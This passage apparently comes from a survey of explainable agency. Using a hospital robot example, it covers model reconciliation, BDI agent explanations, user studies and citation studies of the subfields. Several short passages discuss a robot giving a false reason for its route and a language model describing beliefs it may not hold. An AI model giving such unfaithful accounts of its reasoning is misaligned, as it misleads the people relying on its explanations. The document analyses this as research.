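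Some participants in the warehouse trial wanted to know the logic behind an action, as well as what would happen without it. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, partly address this by looking for conflicts between properties that a person might want a plan to have. If someone asked why the robot doesn't collect the laundry on its way, the answer might be that any plan including the laundry would miss the delivery deadline. This answer covers all possible plans, whereas replanning produces a single example. Their first user study suggested that such answers are useful.

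Neither method would necessarily help the nurse, though. Her own figures give 2.5 for the short corridor, and the robot has told her 4.0. She knows the estimates differ, but not whether the robot expects more blockages, expects longer delays or has made an arithmetic mistake.

### Correcting the listener's picture of the task

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that earlier planners explained themselves in a "soliloquy", justifying plans by their own models as if the listener shared them. They propose model reconciliation, in which the planner explains its plan by correcting the listener's model of the task where it differs from the planner's.

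Let Mᴿ be the robot's model and Mᴴ the listener's model of the same task. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. If π doesn't reach the goal in M, its cost is infinite. The robot has chosen a plan π* that is optimal in its own model, so

C(π*, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ).

The listener is puzzled when the plan doesn't look optimal to them, which means that

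C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ).

An explanation is a set of corrections E, each of which replaces something in Mᴴ with what Mᴿ has in its place. A correction can concern the starting facts, the goal, or the preconditions, effects or cost of an action. If M′ is the listener's model after the corrections, the explanation is complete when

C(π*, M′) = C*(M′),

so that the robot's plan is now optimal for the listener too. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest E that achieves this. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book-length account of the approach, keeps essentially the same definition.

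The nurse is wrong about two things, so there are four possible sets of corrections.

| What the robot tells the nurse | Short corridor | Long corridor | Cheaper for the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 3.0 | Short |
| The battery is low | 2.5 | 3.5 | Short |
| p is 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Long |
| Both | 4.0 | 3.5 | Long |

The minimally complete explanation is to tell her that p is 0.4, which is enough on its own. Telling her both facts is also complete, but longer than necessary. Telling her only about the battery makes the robot's choice look worse, because the gap between its route and the best one grows from 0.5 to 1.0. The robot's false claim that it wanted to save the battery would therefore fail this test, however reasonable it sounded.

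Model reconciliation uses the same four cases that produced the Shapley values, but to select the facts that would change the nurse's mind. It also adjusts to the listener without requiring a choice of baseline. The porter, who puts p at 0.5 and assumes a full battery, is wrong on both points but needs no explanation because they already expect the long corridor.

A short explanation can become inadequate when the listener learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, and whose "tuck" action does both. The listener thinks that Fetch can move without doing either, and that tucking affects only the arm. Telling the listener that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify tucking and then moving. But if the listener later learns that moving also requires crouching, the plan looks wrong again,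 because it seems to lack a separate crouch. An explanation is monotonic if no further correction can undermine it. For Fetch, the shortest monotonic explanation is that moving requires crouching and that tucking includes a crouch. In the nurse's case, the shortest explanation is already monotonic, because the long corridor is still the better route when she learns about the battery.

Even a monotonic explanation guarantees only that the listener will accept this one plan. After hearing that p is 0.4, the nurse still thinks that the battery is full, so she expects the robot to take the long corridor whenever p is above 0.2. But the battery is low, which makes the real threshold 0.3. If the robot's estimate fell to 0.25 tomorrow and its battery was still low, it would take the short corridor and surprise her again. The longer explanation would have prevented this. It is worth giving if she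 needs to predict future trips rather than only understand today's.

The definition also excludes false explanations, even ones that would work. If the robot falsely told the nurse that the short corridor was closed, the long one would become optimal in her model, but the definition requires every correction to agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this restriction, a planner could deceive people with explanations that contradict its own model.

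Finding the smallest set of corrections can take a long time. The program starts from the listener's model and tries larger and larger sets, checking each time whether the robot's plan is now optimal. On one problem about stacking blocks, the search took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. How much shorter the explanation gets also varies. In tests with a planetary rover, one or two corrections were enough out of about ten differences, while a delivery problem with five differences needed four or five. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that the smallest explanation is often not unique. If the short corridor were flooded and the door at its far end were locked, either fact alone would be enough. The definition treats the two as equal, but the survey cites evidence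 that people value such explanations differently.

### Tests of reconciliation on people

In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two studies based on a search-and-rescue mission. A robot moves through a damaged building, while a commander outside has a map made before the disaster.

In the first study, 22 participants played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they marked corrections on a teammate's map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. The 12 participants who received only this instruction mostly marked every difference between the maps, probably in part because there were few differences and nobody was short of time. The other ten were also asked to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People can evidently find such short explanations, but these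 participants didn't favour them unless asked to. Participants were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared the cost of the plan with that of the alternatives, as a contrastive explanation would.

The second study had 27 participants, who played the commander. They saw a route and had to judge whether it was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then answered correctly. But when the explanation was complete, the route was always the best one, so someone who simply trusted the robot would have done equally well. A different type of explanation, which mentioned only the differences that affected actions in the plan, provides better evidence. On some maps it could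 show that the route was workable but not that it was the best. Participants generally judged these routes correctly too, which suggests that they were using the corrections. The paper doesn't compare them with people who judged the same routes without an explanation.

In some rounds the robot's route was already the best one on the participant's own map, so by the 2017 definition there was nothing to explain. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The definition assumes that the listener can work out the best plan as well as the planner can, but those who asked evidently couldn't, or didn't want to risk points on their own judgement. Someone who has all the facts but can't follow the calculation needs a different kind of help, such as a comparison with a specific alternative.

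### When the agent doesn't know what the listener believes

In the second study, the experimenters had given the participants their maps, so the robot knew exactly what each participant believed. This is rarely possible outside an experiment. The 2017 paper acknowledged that an agent would normally have to learn the listener's model, which might be less detailed than the agent's own or in a different form. For simplicity, the paper assumed that the model was available.

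If this assumption is wrong, the robot's explanation may not help. A second nurse might agree that p is 0.4 but think that a blockage adds only 1 minute instead of 5. She would then expect the short corridor to take 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.4 minutes and ask the same question as the first nurse. The robot can't tell from the question alone which mistake to correct. Telling her that p is 0.4 would leave her puzzled, because she already believes it.

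One reply is to estimate the listener's model from data. Krarup and colleagues describe a system in which people label whether the actions in sample plans make sense, and a program learns from those labels to predict which plans will seem strange. The robot could use it to predict that taking the long corridor will surprise people. It would be less useful for choosing an explanation, because both nurses would be surprised.

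An agent can also prepare for several possible listeners at once. Krarup and colleagues cite work by Sreedharan on explanations that hold for every model in a set. If the robot says that p is 0.4 and that a blockage adds 5 minutes, both nurses calculate 4.0 for the short corridor and accept the plan. However, each nurse hears something she already knew, and the explanation gets longer as the agent becomes less certain about its audience.

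Abstraction is meant for cases where the listener's model is much simpler than the planner's. Most nurses don't have a number for p. Baier and colleagues list methods that simplify the planner's model before explaining it, so the robot might say only that the short corridor is blocked often enough today to be slower on average. This is easier to understand, but it still assumes that the nurse has misjudged the blockages.

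With dialogue, the planner doesn't need to know the listener's model in advance. In the approach of Krarup and colleagues, it assumes nothing about what the person believes. The person asks a question, looks at the alternative plan and asks another, until they are satisfied. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020) organises such exchanges as arguments for a plan, each with critical questions the user can ask. The second nurse could ask what happens when the corridor is blocked, and would soon discover the 5 minutes. But the person has to choose the questions and examine the answers, and must use the same names for actions and objects as the planner does. In the warehouse trial, participants who saw the highlighted comparisons each asked roughly five questions and spent 24 minutes examining a plan that takes 20 minutes to carry out, which is time a nurse in the middle of a shift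 may not have.

The agent can also avoid the problem by doing what people expect, which planning researchers call explicable behaviour. The hospital robot would take the short corridor, with an expected cost of 4.0 instead of 3.5. The difference was much larger in the search-and-rescue studies. The robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed two or three corrections to explain, while the plans that matched the commander's map cost 16. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction. This approach also depends on knowing what people expect, but not why they expect it.

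All of these replies concern what the agent knows about the listener, but the agent itself may be mistaken. The nurse walks down the short corridor every day, so her estimate of 0.1 could easily be better than the robot's 0.4. If so, model reconciliation in its basic form would persuade her to adopt the robot's error, because it changes only the listener's model. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that the listener might dispute the correction and get the robot to update its model instead, but their method doesn't cover how this would happen. Krarup and colleagues explicitly accept that a person may end the exchange by rejecting the planner's plan in favour of their own.

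To decide which of them is right, the nurse would need to know where the 0.4 came from. The planning model contains only the number, so the answer has to come from a record of what the robot saw and concluded.

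## Explanation by intelligent agents: beliefs, goals and reasons

Many programs in intelligent-agent research keep separate records of the information they treat as true, the goals they pursue and the actions they have decided to take, and build explanations from these records. The standard design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, whose three terms come from a philosophical theory of how people decide what to do.

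*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) summarises the usual version of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. The agent stores beliefs about itself and its surroundings, which can be incomplete or wrong, and updates them through perception, reasoning or messages from other agents. It has desires, which programmers often call goals, and commits to intentions to achieve them. It also has a library of plans, which are recipes of actions that should achieve a goal. A programmer usually writes these plans in advance, whereas a planner works out a new sequence of actions for each task.

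### How an answer comes out of the program

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025), each plan has a trigger, a context condition and a body. The trigger is an event, such as gaining a new goal. The context condition is what the agent must believe before it can use the plan. The body is a series of steps, some of which may call other plans. When an event matches the trigger and the agent's beliefs satisfy the context condition, the agent adopts the plan as an intention. The hospital robot might have three plans.

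| Trigger | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
| New goal: medicine delivered quickly | The pharmacy has the medicine | Load the medicine, get to the ward, hand it over |
| New goal: at the ward | The short corridor is probably clear | Take the short corridor |
| New goal: at the ward | The short corridor might be blocked | Take the long corridor |

Suppose the robot adds the belief "the short corridor might be blocked" whenever its estimate p is above 0.3, the point at which the long corridor becomes the better route on a low battery. Today p is 0.4, so the robot has this belief. It adopts the delivery plan, loads the medicine and gains the goal of reaching the ward. This goal can trigger two plans, but the robot's beliefs satisfy only the condition for the long corridor.

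When the nurse asks why the robot went that way, a program finds the action in the robot's record and looks up the plan that contained it. That plan's condition supplies a belief, and the delivery plan above it supplies a goal. The robot can then say that it wanted the medicine delivered quickly and believed the short corridor might be blocked. MYCIN answered WHY in much the same way, by moving up a tree of goals. This procedure could not produce the false reply about saving the battery, because none of the plan conditions involves the battery.

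For the same reason, the robot can't report that the battery counted against its route. The programmer calculated the 0.3 from the battery penalty and the 5-minute delay but put only the result into the program. Swartout found this kind of gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which could report a dose reduction but not the medical fact behind it. A BDI agent's explanation can be faithful to its program and still leave out the reasons behind the beliefs and goals that someone wrote into it.

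### Reasons and causes

Much of this work relies on the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour, which Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer summarise in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*. In this theory, people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, as when someone wakes up because she heard the alarm. They explain intentional behaviour mainly by reasons, which are the beliefs and goals the person acted on. Citing the intention itself, as in "she did it because she intended to", adds nothing. People can also explain how the person came to have that belief or goal (the causal history of the reason), or what enabled the action to succeed.

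If the robot's wheels slip on a wet floor and it hits a wall, the water is a cause of the collision, but the robot had no reason for it. The robot's belief that the short corridor is blocked is a reason for taking the long one, even if the short corridor turns out to have been clear all day. The bed it found parked there in the morning is part of the causal history of that reason.

Maartje de Graaf and Malle applied the theory to autonomous systems in 2017. According to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they argue that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for one another. Some evidence supports the first claim, since people in several experiments have used beliefs and desires to explain what robots did. These terms are therefore familiar to listeners, but the experiments don't establish whether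 a particular robot contains anything that matches them.

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and reported findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know about. Explanations between people are contrastive, as Fox and colleagues also argued. They are selective, because people pick one or two causes from many and rarely expect to hear all of them. They are also social, because the explainer considers what the listener seems to believe. Miller also concluded that citing a probability is less effective than naming a cause, and that a statistical pattern does not satisfy people unless they are also told its cause.

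The robot's answer is appropriately selective, giving one goal and one belief. It is also partly contrastive, because the belief explains why the robot ruled out the short corridor. But the answer isn't adapted to the nurse, who also believes that the short corridor might be blocked but puts the chance at 0.1. She could accept the answer and still think the robot had chosen badly. Telling her that p is 0.4 would correct her, as model reconciliation requires. On Miller's account, it would be better to add that the robot found a bed in the corridor this morning. The bed is a cause, it explains why the robot's estimate is higher than hers, and she can check whether it is still there.

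### What the agent has to store

The robot can mention the bed only if it recorded finding it. To make such answers possible, Langley and colleagues proposed content that supports explanation, an episodic memory, and a way to retrieve answers from that memory. They expected the content to include numbers as well as symbols. They wanted the memory to include unexpected events that made the agent revise a plan, and compared this memory to the "think-aloud" records that psychologists collect from people solving problems. When retrieving an answer, the agent might need to ask what the person meant.

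Earlier systems had some of this. Johnson built Debrief to explain a simulated fighter pilot's decisions by rerunning them. For each decision, its episodic memory stored only what had changed in the situation since the last recorded event. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run, but the memory stored only several hundred entries, which were enough to rebuild the situation.

Debrief could explain beliefs as well as actions. It searched its memory for the moment when a belief appeared, identified the reasoning step under way at the time, and tested whether that step would produce the belief again. For example, it could explain that the pilot thought the rules of engagement allowed an attack because the other aircraft was known to be hostile, the pilot had identified it electronically, and a surveillance aircraft had confirmed this. Johnson added this ability after trying Debrief with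 US Naval Reserve fighter pilots, who often wanted to question statements in its explanations. Like the nurse, they wanted the causal history of a reason. The trials are useful evidence of what experts ask, but the paper gives no figures from them, so they are weaker evidence of how well Debrief answered.

Because Debrief worked by removing features of the situation, it could also fail to explain a decision that depended on something being absent. For instance, a pilot might attack because there was no sign of a second aircraft. Programmers could avoid this problem by storing an explicit value such as "unknown" in place of the missing information.

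The Army training game by van Lent and colleagues logged every shot and every change to a unit or its task, producing thousands or tens of thousands of records per mission, but it stored little that could serve as reasons. Its menu offered five questions about a platoon's mission, progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition, none of which began with "why". The program could report that soldiers secure the perimeter before they assault a building, but it could not explain what the perimeter was for, because its programmers had included the order of the steps without their purpose. The team had also removed explanations for smaller units, partly because these exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Langley and colleagues later described the game as able to deal with counterfactual questions, but van Lent and colleagues write that, unlike Debrief, it ran no "what if" simulations.

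BDI agents supply more of the missing content because their programmers have to write down goals and conditions anyway. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010) presented a model for virtual training that explained a character's actions by its beliefs and goals. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a method that keeps a log of the agent's past mental states and actions. When someone asks for an explanation, an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals to include from the log. The review adds that trainees may learn from these explanations that they had made false assumptions about what a character was thinking.

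### Adding what the agent values

A goal and a belief are enough to explain an action when the belief rules out every alternative. Often several options remain, and the agent chooses the one it prefers. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) covers these cases by adding a third kind of reason from Malle's theory, valuings, which express an attitude for or against an action or its outcome.

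Their example is Jo, an academic visiting another university who wants coffee. The kitchen has a free but poor substitute, which takes a staff card. A colleague named Ann has a good machine in her office, and a shop a few buildings away sells good coffee. The program stores these possibilities as a goal tree, with actions at the bottom. Each goal above them either needs all of its subgoals or offers a choice between them. To explain an action, the program follows the tree down to it and collects the conditions that had to hold. At each choice, it adds

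- the condition that made the chosen option possible;
- the conditions that ruled out other options;
- the agent's preference for the chosen option over any others that were still open;
- any options that the agent had already tried without success.

If Ann is out, Jo's explanation for going to the shop is that Jo had money, Ann was not in her office, and Jo prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. If Ann leaves for a meeting while Jo is on the way to her office, the explanation includes the failed attempt. The program can also add the goal and explain a preparatory step by what that step made possible, for example that Jo went to the kitchen to use the machine there.

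The program can report the preferences that counted against a choice as well as those that favored it. It might explain that Jo chose the kitchen despite the poor coffee because it was cheaper and closer. Both corridors were open to the hospital robot, so it needs this form of explanation if it really chooses by weighing the advantages and disadvantages of each route. It would say that it preferred the long corridor, despite the low battery, because that route is quicker on average today. The word "despite" marks the low battery as a factor against the choice, as does the battery's Shapley value of −0.5.

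### Experiments on beliefs and goals

A short answer may have room for only one reason, so researchers have tested whether people would rather hear a belief or a goal. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues gave 30 people explanations of 11 actions by an agent that cooked pancakes. They used three rules to choose the explanations and assigned ten people to each. Under the first rule, the explanation was the goal directly above the action; under the second, the belief that enabled the action; and under the third, what the agent would do next. The goal did slightly better on average, but the best rule depended on the action. When participants built their own explanations from the agent's goals and beliefs, every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal.

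Later results also vary. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) programmed a small humanoid robot as a BDI agent to help people manage type 1 diabetes. They compared the preferences of 19 children and 19 adults, and the adults were significantly more likely to prefer explanations that gave goals.

In a much larger survey, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, asked 468 people in the UK about a household robot. Each participant read descriptions of 28 actions, such as preparing a meal, with one explanation for each. Seven explanations gave a belief ("It was close to a usual mealtime"), seven gave a goal, seven gave both, and seven only restated the action. Participants rated the usefulness of each explanation from 1 to 7, so the total for each type could range from 7 to 49. The median total was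 42 for both, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restating the action.

The difference between the scores for beliefs and goals was not statistically significant. It became significant when the team subtracted each person's score for the restated actions and compared only the other three types. But subtracting the same number from both scores can't change which one a person rated higher. The new result must come from running the test on three types instead of four, so it is weak evidence that people prefer beliefs.

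Wang and colleagues found a far larger difference. They described a kitchen robot doing something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher first when the user had asked it to clear cups from the table. Thirty-three people from several academic institutions rated six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave only the overall goal averaged 1.59, barely more than the 1.53 for those that only named an action. The highest-rated kind, averaging 4.38, gave the key facts behind the choice, such as the robot being unable to open the dishwasher with its hands full. Explanations that listed many of the robot's current beliefs averaged 3.88, and those that listed its intentions averaged 3.34.

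Malle's theory suggests why explanations that cite goals did so badly here. As Kopecka and colleagues explain it, people can usually infer a goal from the action and its setting, because most people want similar things in similar situations, but beliefs are harder to guess. Wang's participants knew what the user had asked for, so they learned almost nothing from hearing the goal. In the UK survey, people read about isolated actions and had less context from which to infer the goal. The nurse, like Wang's participants, already knows the goal, which is to deliver medicine. If the robot could give her only one reason, it should be the one about the corridor.

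Wang and colleagues also asked when people want an explanation. Each extra point of surprise on a 5-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by about 3.3. They therefore propose that a robot keep a list of the actions each user expects to follow one another, and explain itself only when its next action is not on the list. After explaining an action, the robot adds it to the list. This list is a much simpler model of the listener than model reconciliation needs. It is enough for deciding when to explain, but not for finding out which of the nurse's beliefs is wrong.

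Preferences seem to matter more than beliefs or goals. In the first test of the coffee explanations, 109 people ranked five versions. They favoured a version that combined preferences with beliefs and one that compared the coffee with the alternatives. Both ranked above Harbers's form, which gives a goal and an enabling belief ("I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room").

In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) repeated the comparison with an imaginary phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket. Including a preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about 11. Including a belief multiplied them by 2.3 and including a goal by 1.7, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Mentioning what a step made possible reduced the odds by 69%, but only the longest explanation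 included this, so people may have disliked its length instead.

Explanations that state a preference may help partly by contrasting the choice with an alternative. The assistant's stated preference, that the bus is quicker than walking, does this. In the coffee study, the statement that this was the best coffee available also expressed a preference but named no alternative, and it came last in two of the three groups. Participants may have wanted to know what the choice was better than, as Miller's review would predict.

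Most of these results are ratings or rankings, which don't show whether people understood the agent or could predict what it would do next. People's opinions of the robot also affect the results. In the UK survey, those who felt more positive about the robot gave higher ratings even to explanations that merely restated the action. An explanation's effect on behaviour can be quite different from its ratings. Kaptein's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, concludes that giving children no explanation can make them follow a robot's suggestions more often. Which reason works best may also depend on what the explanation is for. *Changing users health behaviour intentions*, a study of a virtual adviser that recommended ways for students to manage stress, finds that goal-based explanations are needed when a recommendation requires people to want something new.

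The bus ticket, coffee and household robot scenarios are also limited as tests of explainable agency because people judged written explanations of described behaviour, so their ratings could not depend on whether an explanation was faithful. Even the robot's false claim about saving the battery would fit the format of these explanations, since it cites a goal and a belief.

### When nobody programmed the beliefs

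Anyone with access to a BDI program can check such a claim by looking for the goal and the belief and seeing whether they led to the action. Even then, the explanation may mislead. If the conditions for both corridors held and the program took whichever plan came first in its library, the real explanation would be the order of the library. If a programmer wrote code that set "the short corridor might be blocked" to true every weekday morning, the robot would report its belief correctly, but the nurse would wrongly assume that it had evidence.

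The problem is greater when a trained network chooses the actions and nobody has written beliefs or goals into it. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, considers a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle starts to merge. It could have slowed smoothly, or kept its speed on the prediction that the other driver would yield. A passenger would naturally say that the car thought the other driver would not yield. An engineer can check this reason if the car stored such a prediction; otherwise, it is a metaphor for whatever the network computed. A language model can produce such metaphors itself, in fluent sentences about what it believed and wanted.

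An agent's behaviour alone rarely determines which beliefs to attribute to it. Suppose a network controls the hospital robot and chooses the long corridor. An observer might say that it put the chance of a blockage at 0.4 and expected a delay of 5 minutes, so the short corridor would take an expected 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.0 minutes. A chance of 0.2 and a delay of 10 minutes also give 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.0, and therefore the same choice. In the original robot, the chance and the delay are separate numbers that an engineer can look up, but the network may contain neither pair.

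Attributed beliefs can still be useful if people treat them as predictions and test them. An engineer could charge the battery, make sure the short corridor is blocked, and offer the robot a 9-minute way round. A robot that acts as if a blockage adds 5 minutes should take the short corridor and wait, for a total of 7 minutes. One that acts as if it adds 10 should go round, because the short corridor would take 12. If the robot's choices fit the 5-minute figure over many such trials, the nurse can use that figure to predict its choices in similar situations. She would have less reason to rely on it in situations unlike those tested, because the figure summarises the robot's past choices and may not correspond to anything the network uses to make them.

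## How separate the subfields are: what the literature studies show

Researchers in machine learning, planning and intelligent agents would each explain the hospital robot differently. The organisers of the 2022 AAAI workshop thought that these researchers mostly didn't read and use one another's work, and that explainable agency had developed unevenly. Citations can help show how separate the subfields are, because researchers normally cite the papers they use. Three studies have mapped citations in research on explanation, although none was designed to compare these subfields.

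### Citation maps of the whole field

Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) made the earliest map, in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*. They started with 289 core papers on explanation, chosen partly from their own knowledge and partly by keyword search, and then collected 12,412 papers that cited this core. The map places two core papers close together if many later papers cite both.

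Research on intelligent agents lay close on the map to research on recommender systems and on context-aware systems, which use sensors to adapt to what a person is doing. Interpretable classifiers and algorithmic fairness were developing mostly independently. Methods for extracting rules from neural networks were isolated, although researchers were still publishing new ones. Newer work on interpretable machine learning had few links to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, whereas older methods for explaining classifiers had been closer to them. Abdul and colleagues suggest that the older techniques may be obsolete, that the newer researchers may be working on different problems, or that they may have neglected past work, but the map doesn't show which explanation is right.

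This is some evidence of a divide between machine learning and agents. However, the "intelligent agents" on the map are largely software that helps people make decisions or manage tasks, so the cluster is not the same as research on BDI agents. No cluster represents planning. Planning research might have been isolated from the rest, or the core might have contained few planning papers because the keyword search used general terms such as "interpretable" and "black box".

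Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, found that research on explainable AI was becoming more connected across disciplines. In a collection of 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022, a growing proportion had authors from two or more disciplines, and citations between disciplines were also increasing. But these disciplines are broad, such as computer science, medicine, psychology and law. Planning, machine learning and agent research all fall within computer science, so a planning paper that cited only other planning papers would look the same as one that cited all three. Citations between computer science and medicine could therefore be increasing while the subfields within computer science cite each other less.

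Citation totals can also overstate how closely two disciplines are linked. In Jacovi's collection, 44% of computer scientists' citations to legal research went to a single paper, "Accountable Algorithms".

Jacovi lists the ten computer science papers that computer scientists cited most. Eight present methods for explaining learned models, including LIME and SHAP. The other two are Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper on interpretability and Miller's review of the social sciences. None of the ten presents a method for explaining plans. This fits the organisers' view that most work had concentrated on learned models, but Jacovi's collection probably exaggerates the imbalance. The keyword search required a paper to contain two phrases from a list that included "saliency" and "feature attribution" but had no term specific to plans, policies or agents. Jacovi also added papers from other researchers' lists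 and by following citations, but warns that the collection still favours papers that use the chosen keywords.

Research on robots is especially easy to miss in this way. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, point out that researchers who study agents with bodies often use other words for explainability, such as "transparency" or "legibility". If a collection leaves out those papers, an analysis of it can't show whether they are linked to the rest.

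### How to find a silo or a gap

Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, reduced this problem by expanding Jacovi's collection. They added any paper that cited, or was cited by, more than one paper already in it, which gave them 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations. They then used a program to find groups of papers that cited one another unusually often, and treated each group as a research area. They repeated this for each year and traced 435 areas over time, of which 163 had dissolved before 2023.

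They measured contact between two areas by how many of the possible citations between them exist. If area i has nᵢ papers, area j has nⱼ, and there are cᵢⱼ citations between them, the score is

pᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / (nᵢ × nⱼ).

If two areas have 50 papers each, there are 2,500 possible pairs of papers between them, so 25 citations from one area to the other would give a score of 0.01. Cunningham and Greene looked for silos by adding up each area's scores with all the others and picking out the areas with the lowest totals.

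A low score between two areas doesn't always matter. Soil chemists, for example, have little reason to cite research on chatbots. Cunningham and Greene therefore also looked for gaps, where two areas cite each other much less than expected. They used a regression to predict each pair's score from the similarity of the papers' text and the similarity of the two areas' links to the rest of the network. A pair with a predicted score of 0.01 and a real score of 0.001, for instance, had a gap. Gaps are a better test of missed opportunities than low scores alone, although this test assumes that areas with similar text and similar links have something to learn from each other.

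The five most isolated areas in 2023 were

- general work on feature selection and classification;
- the prediction of clicks on online content;
- soil, water and nitrous oxide emissions;
- the diagnosis of COVID-19 from chest images;
- models that predict disease and survival in patients.

Most of these are applications, and they are only relatively isolated. The COVID-19 area still exchanged citations with 165 others. Cunningham and Greene connect its relative isolation to a review that found that flaws in the machine learning made all the imaging systems unfit for clinical use. More contact with methods researchers might have prevented those flaws, but the citation data can't show that.

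Most of the largest gaps were between a method and a possible use for it, or between two groups applying AI to similar problems. For example, research on counterfactual explanations had less contact than predicted with research on medical images and on conversational systems. Contrastive explanation also had large gaps, but its keywords suggest that the area concerns a mathematical technique for choosing examples rather than the contrastive questions that planning researchers study.

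Planning, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and intelligent agents do not appear by name in the published tables of silos and gaps, so the study does not directly measure how far apart machine learning, planning and agent research are. It doesn't show that they are well connected either, because the tables list only the most extreme cases. An area on planning could have an ordinary score, or planning papers could be spread over several areas. Cunningham and Greene released their data and code, so someone could pick out the relevant papers and calculate the real and predicted scores.

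### What a direct test would look like

No published study seems to have done this, even in 2025 or 2026. Two recent studies of other fields suggest how it might work.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on reward models, which score an AI system's outputs so that it can learn from the scores, with research on evaluation metrics, which score outputs to measure their quality. The study classified cited papers by words such as "reward" or "metric" in their titles or abstracts. Evaluation papers tended to cite other evaluation papers, though from several research fields, while reward model papers mostly cited one another and concentrated on machine learning venues. A similar study of explainable agency would need to count citations in each direction, because planning researchers might often cite machine learning papers but rarely be cited in return.

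Signal words would work less well for explainable agency, because "agent", "policy" and "model" occur in all three subfields and "model" changes its meaning between them. A language model could classify whole papers instead. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) used this approach on papers about simulations of many interacting individuals, such as cells or animals, and found largely distinct communities. The paper acknowledges that its counts do not distinguish a passing mention of a paper from work that builds on it. Counting citations between planning and machine learning would have the same problem, because many planning papers might cite SHAP in their introductions only to distinguish their own work from it.

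The evidence on these subfields is indirect. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) lists separate workshops on explanation at the main planning conference, the main conference on agents and a general AI conference. Separate workshops make it easy for researchers to meet only people in their own subfield. But the survey also compares explanations of plans to LIME and discusses saliency maps for learned policies, so at least some planning researchers were reading the machine learning literature.

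The boundary between planning and agents may be weaker than the one around machine learning. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 papers from 2008 to 2018 on agents and robots that explain themselves. It deliberately excluded research on interpreting machine learning models but included several planning papers, among them the original paper on model reconciliation. Nine of the 62 systems were BDI agents and only two used STRIPS, a standard way of describing planning problems. The review gives no design for another 22, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

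### Two small counts

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) looked instead for connections to research on how people explain things. They examined 23 papers on a reading list that the organisers of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI had compiled from researchers' suggestions. The list is evidence of some common ground, since it included LIME, model reconciliation, the Army training game and the 2017 proposal for explainable agency.

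Miller and colleagues judged 17 of the papers to be about explainable AI. Five of these cited social science research on explanation, and only one based its approach on that research. Of the five, two were about planning, two were about systems that reason from past cases, and one was Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper. On this evidence, few researchers were using psychology, which could have given the subfields a shared starting point. Miller and colleagues describe the scan as illustrative, and it can't reflect the influence of Miller's own review, which appeared the same year.

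The other count covers a workshop on explainable agency itself, AAAI's *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Workshop* (2021), held a year before the organisers described the research as disjoint. Its programme lists 25 accepted papers. Judging by their titles, three (12%) are about agents that act over time. One is about learning a model of an agent's actions by asking questions, one tests saliency maps on agents trained by reinforcement learning, and one is about explaining Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures. Two other papers use reinforcement learning or a related technique to produce explanations. Most of the rest are about learned models, on subjects such as feature attribution, counterfactuals and image classifiers.

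A few titles, such as "Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems", are too general to classify, so the true number might be slightly higher. The organisers tried to attract work on agents by inviting Langley and Miller to speak and putting Malle on a panel. Planning and agent researchers may have preferred to send their papers to their own workshops. If so, the low count supports the claim that the subfields met in different places, but it doesn't mean that there was little research on agents.

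### How many papers test explanations on people

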